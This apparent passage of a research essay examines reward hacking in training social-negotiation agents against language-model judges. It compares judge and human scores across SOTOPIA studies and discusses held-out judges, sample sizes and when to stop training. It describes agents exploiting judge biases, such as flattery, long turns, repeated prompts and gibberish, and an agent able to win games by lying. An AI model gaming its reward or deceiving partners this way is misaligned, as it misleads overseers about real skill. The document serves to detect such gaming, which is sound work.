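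The attacker found flaws that people would be unlikely to list in advance. One leading reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human annotators judged the attacker's responses worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

Agents trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. They were also more stable than agents trained on the average score of several reward models, with or without a penalty for disagreement. The repair raised the score on a standard test of reward models only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test would not have shown most of the benefit. The whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

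*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the general approach. Llama models trained on hardened reward models drifted less from their starting behaviour, and a language model judge preferred their answers. That judge could share the reward model's biases, so its preference is weaker evidence than a human comparison.

The search depends on disagreement between reward models, so it misses responses that fool both. Bukharin and colleagues found that greater disagreement was strongly correlated with lower quality in the attacker's responses (−0.70), but almost uncorrelated with quality in normal ones (−0.05). This weak link in normal responses is another reason to be wary of penalising disagreement throughout training.

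The method would suit a reward model like Sotopia-RL's. An attacker could search for lines from a buyer that the reward model scores highly and a second model scores low, such as an announcement that the seller has agreed. Bukharin and colleagues assumed that such responses were bad and labelled them automatically. In a negotiation, some will be clever offers that the second model wrongly scored low, so people should check a sample before the developer trains the reward model to give them low scores.

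### What researchers have tried on social goals

No published experiment appears to have trained a social agent against a critic or an adversarially retrained reward model and then checked for reward hacking. None appears to have compared a jury with a single judge as the training reward, either. Yu and colleagues used several judges in SOTOPIA, but to score the finished agent. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids using a judge by training agents on games and computing the reward from the rules.

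The closest work is *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, by Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They mention averaging over a jury only when discussing limitations, where they say that averaging reduces variance but doesn't remove biases that all judges share, that judges may fail together, and that their theoretical guarantees assume uncorrelated errors. Their experimental setup names a single judge for SOTOPIA, GPT-5-nano, so the results can't show whether a jury helps.

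The experiment tested written feedback. After each attempt, the judge gives a score and explains what went wrong on each dimension. The agent tries again with this criticism in its prompt, and GRPO compares the original and revised attempts in one group. A further update uses the revised attempts alone. The agent gets no feedback during testing, so it must rely on what it learned from the criticism during training.

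The agent was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on SOTOPIA and nine other tasks for about 100 steps. Its rescaled average score across the dimensions on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios rose from 0.277 before training to 0.470 after. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO scored 0.423, a Sotopia-RL agent 0.312, and GPT-5.4 0.300. The agent trained with feedback also kept secrets better than the GRPO agent, which got worse at keeping secrets during training.

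GPT-5-nano was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that particular judge scores highly. Written criticism could speed this up, since it describes what would raise the score, which the agent would otherwise have to infer from the scores alone. Sun and colleagues cite the original human validation of SOTOPIA's GPT-4 judge, but that validation covered a different judge and untrained agents.

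One of their examples shows how hard the scores are to interpret. A seller needs at least $17.30, and the buyer, Samuel, wants a simple cash deal. Early in training, the seller dismisses his offers and scores 1 on its goal. By step 100, it proposes $15 plus a complicated bonus, and Samuel refuses, but the seller scores 3. The judge's explanation for the higher score is that the seller "came close", although neither conversation ended in a sale.

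## Testing whether a higher score is a real gain

The judge that scored Sun and colleagues' trained agent had also supplied its training reward, so asking that judge again would only repeat the result. To find out whether a gain is real, a developer has to replace something that stayed the same throughout training. The options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Test | What it replaces | How a false gain can still pass |
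|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge | The model that scores | The new judge has the same biases |
| New partners | The model the agent talks to | The judge overrates the agent whoever the partner is |
| Rule-checked outcome | The judge's opinion of the result | The agent lied, or did harm the rule does not measure |
| Blind human ratings | The judge | The simulated partner gave in where a person would not |
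| People as partners | The simulated partner | The participants had no reason to resist |

A held-out judge is the easiest check to run because it can score existing transcripts. It should at first use the training judge's instructions and scale, so that any difference in scores comes from the model. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their panel of frontier models for medical and science answers. Compared with human graders, each panel member had a macro-F1 score of 79 to 81 out of 100, which is about how well human graders match one another on similar benchmarks. Macro-F1 penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails. They still call the panel a stronger reference, not the truth.

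Yang and colleagues scored their agent with both the training judge and a held-out judge every 20 training steps and checked whether the scores diverged. A fixed bias in either judge cannot cause divergence, but a bias for or against something that training changes can. If the held-out judge gives long turns lower scores and the agent's turns are getting longer, the scores will diverge even if the training judge is right.

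As is typical of recent SOTOPIA work, *SAVOIR* (2026) tests its agent first with a copy of itself and then with GPT-4o as an unseen partner. But GPT-4o is still the judge, and the agent began its training by imitating GPT-4o's conversations, so the partner is less unfamiliar than "unseen" suggests.

Rule-based checks give the most reliable answers, but only to narrow questions. A program can compare the agreed price with the target, or the developer can enter the agent in games that compute their own results. In *SocialGym*, a judge gave almost every player a perfect score for social rules because deception within a game does not count as a violation, so an agent that had learned to lie could win more games and pass the test. An agent whose game results don't improve hasn't necessarily hacked its reward, since it may have learned something the games don't test, such as how to comfort people.

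Human raters can assess goals that no rule covers. They should see episodes from trained and untrained agents in random order, without knowing which agent produced each one. But their ratings still depend on what the simulated partner wrote. If a simulated seller sold the chair for $80 after the fourth request, raters have to record a sale, even if a real seller would have refused.

Only conversations with people can show whether a human seller would have agreed. Yu and colleagues had people only read transcripts, and left conversations between agents and people to future work. Such a test would randomly assign participants to the trained or the untrained agent and pay them based on their results. A seller who keeps every dollar above $70 has a reason to refuse $80, unlike one who is paid a flat fee. Each participant should play a scenario only once, because the second time they would already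 know what the buyer wants.

### Sotopia-π, the first clear case

In *Sotopia-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B as a social agent using a judge's scores, then had people evaluate the result. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks, models played each task ten times with different pairs of characters, and GPT-4 scored how fully each character achieved its goal.

In the first stage of training, two copies of GPT-4 played the characters, and Mistral learned to imitate their turns. For each task, the filter kept the two conversations with the highest goal scores for each character. It also kept a lower-ranked conversation if both characters scored above the average for the task or the average for all tasks, whichever was lower. In the second stage, which Wang, Yu and colleagues call self-reinforcement, the agent talked to itself and trained on the top 20% of those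 conversations for each task.

Training only on the highest-scoring conversations applies weaker optimization pressure than GRPO, because the agent never learns to avoid low-scoring replies. The agent can still learn the judge's biases. Suppose ten conversations are equally good, and five contain a habit that the judge slightly overrates. If the judge makes no other errors and the filter keeps the top two conversations, both will contain the habit.

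Wang, Yu and colleagues tested each agent with GPT-3.5 as partner, in two conversations for each of SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations:

| Agent | GPT-4's goal score | People's goal score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
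| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The best trained agent scored almost as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the judge, but nearly a point lower than GPT-4 when people were the judges. People still rated the agent 1.40 points above the untrained model, so it had improved, but by only a little over half of the 2.46-point gain in GPT-4's scores.

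Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute the widening gap to optimising GPT-4's scores. Their table suggests a slightly different explanation, because most of the widening (0.91 points) came from imitation, where the filter was fairly loose. Self-reinforcement used a much stricter filter but added only 0.15, and human raters confirmed most of the improvement (0.74 points, compared with 0.89 from GPT-4). Perhaps a small model copies GPT-4's manner more easily than its bargaining, and a GPT-4 judge gives credit for the manner. However, GPT-4's own gap was only 0.64, which suggests that manner alone does not explain the trained model's final gap of 1.42.

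On believability, which the filter did not use, the judge's scores exceeded the human ratings by 3.00 points for the untrained model but by only 1.91 for the best agent, so its overrating did not increase on every dimension.

People also scored the agent's partner, GPT-3.5, whose goal score rose from 2.98 opposite the untrained model to 5.55 opposite the best agent. The partner therefore did better than the best agent, which scored 4.29. When GPT-4 took the agent's place, it scored 5.25 and its partner scored 3.64. Wang, Yu and colleagues read this as a sign that the trained agent reaches agreements that satisfy both sides. The scores would also fit an agent that gives in early and a judge that overrates the deals the agent gets. Comparing the terms of those deals with each side's target would help to decide between these explanations.

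These results come from only 28 conversations per agent. In paired tests of the human scores, the best agent's lead over the untrained model fell just short of significance (p = 0.059), and its deficit against GPT-4 was far from significant (p = 0.213). Wang, Yu and colleagues report no test of the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. They also discarded and replaced about 20% of the ratings because two raters disagreed strongly, for example by more than five points on the goal score. Raters disagreed less often about good conversations, so this rule probably affected the weaker agents more. Keeping both ratings and adding a third would avoid this problem.

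### Sotopia-RL with other judges and partners

Yu and colleagues trained their agents harder, with GRPO and a reward model built from GPT-4o's ratings, and they tested for reward hacking directly. Their conclusion is that the consistent improvement across judges and partners indicates "no reward hacking". First they kept the partner fixed and changed the judge. All scores are for the hard scenarios:

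| Judge | Imitation only | Goal score alone | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 |

Every judge ranked the three agents in the same order. The agent trained on three dimensions led the one trained on the goal alone by 0.56 to 0.90 points. GPT-4o, whose ratings had shaped the reward, gave it one of the smaller leads. If the agent had mainly learned GPT-4o's peculiarities, GPT-4o should have given it the largest lead. These results are good evidence against a hack that works on only one judge.

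Then they kept GPT-4o as judge and changed the partner:

| Partner | Imitation only | Goal score alone | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The agent trained on three dimensions again came first every time, but its lead over the imitation agent ranged from 1.48 points with GPT-4o as partner to 0.17 with Claude. A lead of 0.17 could easily be chance, since Yu and colleagues report scores 0.22 apart for the same agent, partner and judge (7.39 here and 7.17 in another table).

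The agent trained on the goal score alone scored below the agent that had only imitated GPT-4o when its partner was DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B, so much of its apparent gain depended on its partner. A developer who tested it only with the imitation agent as its partner would have reported an improvement of 0.45 points.

Yu and colleagues never changed the judge and the partner at the same time. If all these models overrated an agent and people did not, neither table would show it, so the human ratings are the most informative part of their evaluation.

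### What people thought of the same agents

Four annotators from within the project scored 28 conversations for each agent, two annotators to a conversation, without knowing which method had produced which character. They had first rated five practice conversations and settled their differences:

| Agent | GPT-4o | People | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
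| Goal score alone | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Yu and colleagues report that people also gave their final agent the highest score, but they don't compare the gains at each step. Subtracting one row of their results from the next shows that replacing Sotopia-π with reinforcement learning on the goal score added 0.37 points according to GPT-4o and 0.39 according to people, so that gain looks entirely real. Adding the other two dimensions then raised the score by 0.60 according to GPT-4o but only 0.09 according to people.

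Over both steps combined, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.97 and human scores rose by 0.48. On these averages, part of the gain is real, but the gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores also widened. The rising correlation is consistent with this because correlation ignores the level of the scores. GPT-4o got better at telling the final agent's good episodes from its bad ones while overrating them by more on average. In Sotopia-π, the correlation fell as the gap grew, so a developer can't rely on a rise or fall in the correlation to tell whether the gap is growing.

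Longer turns could explain the final agent's extra half point, since it wrote the longest turns, but not the first 1.4 points of the gap. The Sotopia-π agent wrote the shortest turns and still had a gap of 1.43, and the goal-trained agent wrote nearly 50% more words per turn without any increase in the gap.

The half point is also uncertain because Yu and colleagues give no standard errors or confidence intervals for these averages. In addition, the GPT-4o column matches their results for all 140 conversations on the hard scenarios to the second decimal place, so it may not describe the 28 that people rated. Wang, Yu and colleagues reported GPT-4's scores for both sets in *Sotopia-π*. Their best agent averaged 5.71 on the 28 and 5.34 on the 140, while their imitation agent averaged 4.82 and 5.25. Differences of about 0.4 in either direction could produce or hide most of the widening. Yu and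 colleagues must have had GPT-4o's scores for the rated conversations to compute the correlations, and publishing those averages would remove the second doubt.

The paper also lists the imitation-only agent among the four that people rated but gives no human score for it. Reinforcement learning started from that agent, so the gap between its judge and human scores is the baseline for measuring any inflation.

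### How many conversations people need to rate

A developer who wants to know whether people really prefer the new agent can have both agents play the same scenarios and compare their scores pair by pair. This removes the variation that comes from some scenarios being harder than others. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the developer wants to detect a true average difference of $\delta$, the number of pairs needed is

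$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a difference of 0.3,

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2.5^2}{0.3^2} \approx 545$$

The assumed standard deviation of 2.5 has some support. In *Sotopia-π*, the best agent scored 1.40 points higher than the untrained model in human ratings, with a t-value of 2.07. The p-value is consistent with 14 pairs, one for each scenario, so these figures imply a standard deviation of about $1.40 / 2.07 \times \sqrt{14} \approx 2.5$. The same calculation gives 2.7 for the comparison with GPT-4 and 3.9 for the comparison with the imitation agent. Each pair probably averages two conversations, in which case single conversations vary even more. With a standard deviation of 3.9, the developer would need about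 1,330 pairs.

The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| True difference | Pairs needed if $\sigma$ = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 136 |
| 0.3 | 545 |
| 0.09 | about 6,050 |

The human ratings raise a serious question about whether Sotopia-RL's last step was a real gain, but 28 pairs are too few to answer it. The margin of error is about 0.9 points either way, so the 0.09-point rise in human ratings is compatible with a true gain of 0.6, the rise in GPT-4o's scores, and also with a loss. If the change in the gap between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings varies about as much from pair to pair, the 0.51-point widening is also within the noise, and confirming it would take roughly 190 pairs.

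An adequate study is affordable. Wang, Yu and colleagues paid their American raters $1.50 per conversation. At that rate, having two raters score each conversation in 545 pairs would cost about $3,300. Detecting a difference of 0.09 would cost about $36,000, but a difference that small probably doesn't matter.

More conversations can't make up for too few scenarios. Spreading 545 pairs over SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios would give about 39 pairs per scenario. The result would be precise for those 14 scenarios but provide little evidence about others. It is better to write new scenarios and play each once or twice.

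### Another team's re-test

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues changed the judge and the partners together when they used Sotopia-RL as a baseline for *SocialRL*. They rebuilt its training on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested the agent on 259 held-out scenarios with four partners. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, counted a goal as achieved only if it could quote the partner's agreement. The averages over the four partners were as follows, with relationship change on a scale from −100 to 100:

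| Agent | Goal achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 31.1 |
| Imitation only | 47.4% | 29.2 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 26.0 |

The Sotopia-RL model achieved its goal 6.3 percentage points more often than the untrained model. Its training begins with imitation, though, which accounts for 5.1 of those points, so reinforcement learning added only 1.2. Yu and colleagues had also rewarded the relationship explicitly, and on their hard scenarios GPT-4o's rating of it rose from 2.49 after imitation to 3.41 after reinforcement learning. But in the re-test, the relationship got worse at each stage of training. The two measures differ somewhat, since the re-test covered only how the partner's liking for the agent had changed, while SOTOPIA's relationship dimension also includes social standing. Still, a judge that overrates flattery or warmth would produce this pattern.

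On the hard scenarios, with goal scores from 0 to 10, the gain depended heavily on the partner:

| Partner | Untrained | Imitation only | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 5.17 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 3.94 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.34 |

The agent was trained from Qwen2.5-7B by talking to copies of itself, so the first row, where Qwen2.5-7B is its partner, is the closest to its training. It gained about a point and a half there. With the two strongest partners it did no better than the untrained model, allowing for variation between repeated evaluations, and with GPT-5.5 it scored well below the imitation agent. Yu and colleagues' own definition of reward hacking includes gains that depend on a particular partner, so it would cover the agent's gains here.

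That is hard to reconcile with their test of five partners, in which the largest gain came with GPT-4o. The rebuilt agent may be worse than the original. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune this one. The comparison between the two methods is also uneven, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a held-out judge for Sotopia-RL but apparently supplied the outcome reward for *SocialRL*'s own agents. The comparison of Sotopia-RL with imitation doesn't have this problem, since neither agent trained on that judge. Yu and colleagues have published their trained agent, so anyone could run it with the newer partners and the stricter judge to check whether the rebuilding explains the discrepancy.

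### When to stop training

If an agent learns real skill first and only later learns to inflate its score, stopping training at the right time keeps most of the skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the classic evidence for this order. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, and then optimised language models against a proxy while recording the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

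The study plotted the gold score against how far the trained model had moved from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two models' outputs, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold score returns to its starting level at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for instance, the true gain peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is about 4.5, has dropped to 1.35 by $d = 8$, and is gone by $d = 12.2$.

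Many training recipes include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score for a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve shape in methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The paper used GPT-4's preference as a stand-in for true quality, so the real decline could have started earlier than the curves suggest.

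*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for taking the proxy as given without examining how much drift the proxy's training data could support. Its theory treats the amount of preference data and the amount of drift allowed as separate budgets. Accurate scaling laws are still a goal, so a developer can't yet look up a safe stopping point. Nobody appears to have measured a scaling law for social goals, and its constants would have to come from human ratings of the agent in question.

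The practical alternative is to save the agent at intervals and have people rate each saved version, or checkpoint. Suppose the results look like this:

| Training step | Training judge | Held-out judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 300 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

The developer should keep the agent from step 200. After that, the training judge's score rises by another 0.6 points while the scores people give stay flat, so further training mostly teaches the agent what raises that judge's score. The held-out judge's score is still rising at step 400, so a developer who relied on it would stop too late.

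Waiting for human scores to fall would also be too late. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping a run after several consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and returning to the best checkpoint. In the example, human scores decline only once, by 0.1, so the rule would let training continue. The rule was also tested on artificial training curves modelled on the 2022 results, in which a decline always follows hacking. A social agent's actual performance may instead plateau while its judged score keeps rising.

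Human ratings of every checkpoint are expensive, so a developer may want to use judge models to narrow down which checkpoints people rate. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a case study of AI-written farming advice, gives this approach some support. A language model revised explanations for rice growers over several rounds, and experts thought that quality peaked and then declined. Judge models overrated the explanations by 1.4 to 2.3 points on every criterion, but their average score peaked within one round of the experts'. A judge can overrate every version and still find the peak if it orders the versions correctly. The study recommends using screened judges to decide when to stop revising and experts to check the selected version.

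However, nobody had optimized the rice explanations to score well with those judges. When an agent's training exploits a bias that several judges share, held-out scores can be misleading, as in the invented example above. For a social agent, it would be safer to use held-out judges to find the checkpoint where their scores first start rising more slowly, then have people rate that checkpoint and a few earlier ones.

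Raters should score all these checkpoints in one shuffled batch on the same scenarios, because people's standards drift over weeks. The developer should then collect fresh ratings of the chosen checkpoint on new scenarios before reporting a score, because the highest of several noisy averages has probably been raised by chance. If five checkpoints are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.2, the highest will overstate its checkpoint's quality by about 0.23 points on average, almost as much as the difference that 545 pairs can detect.
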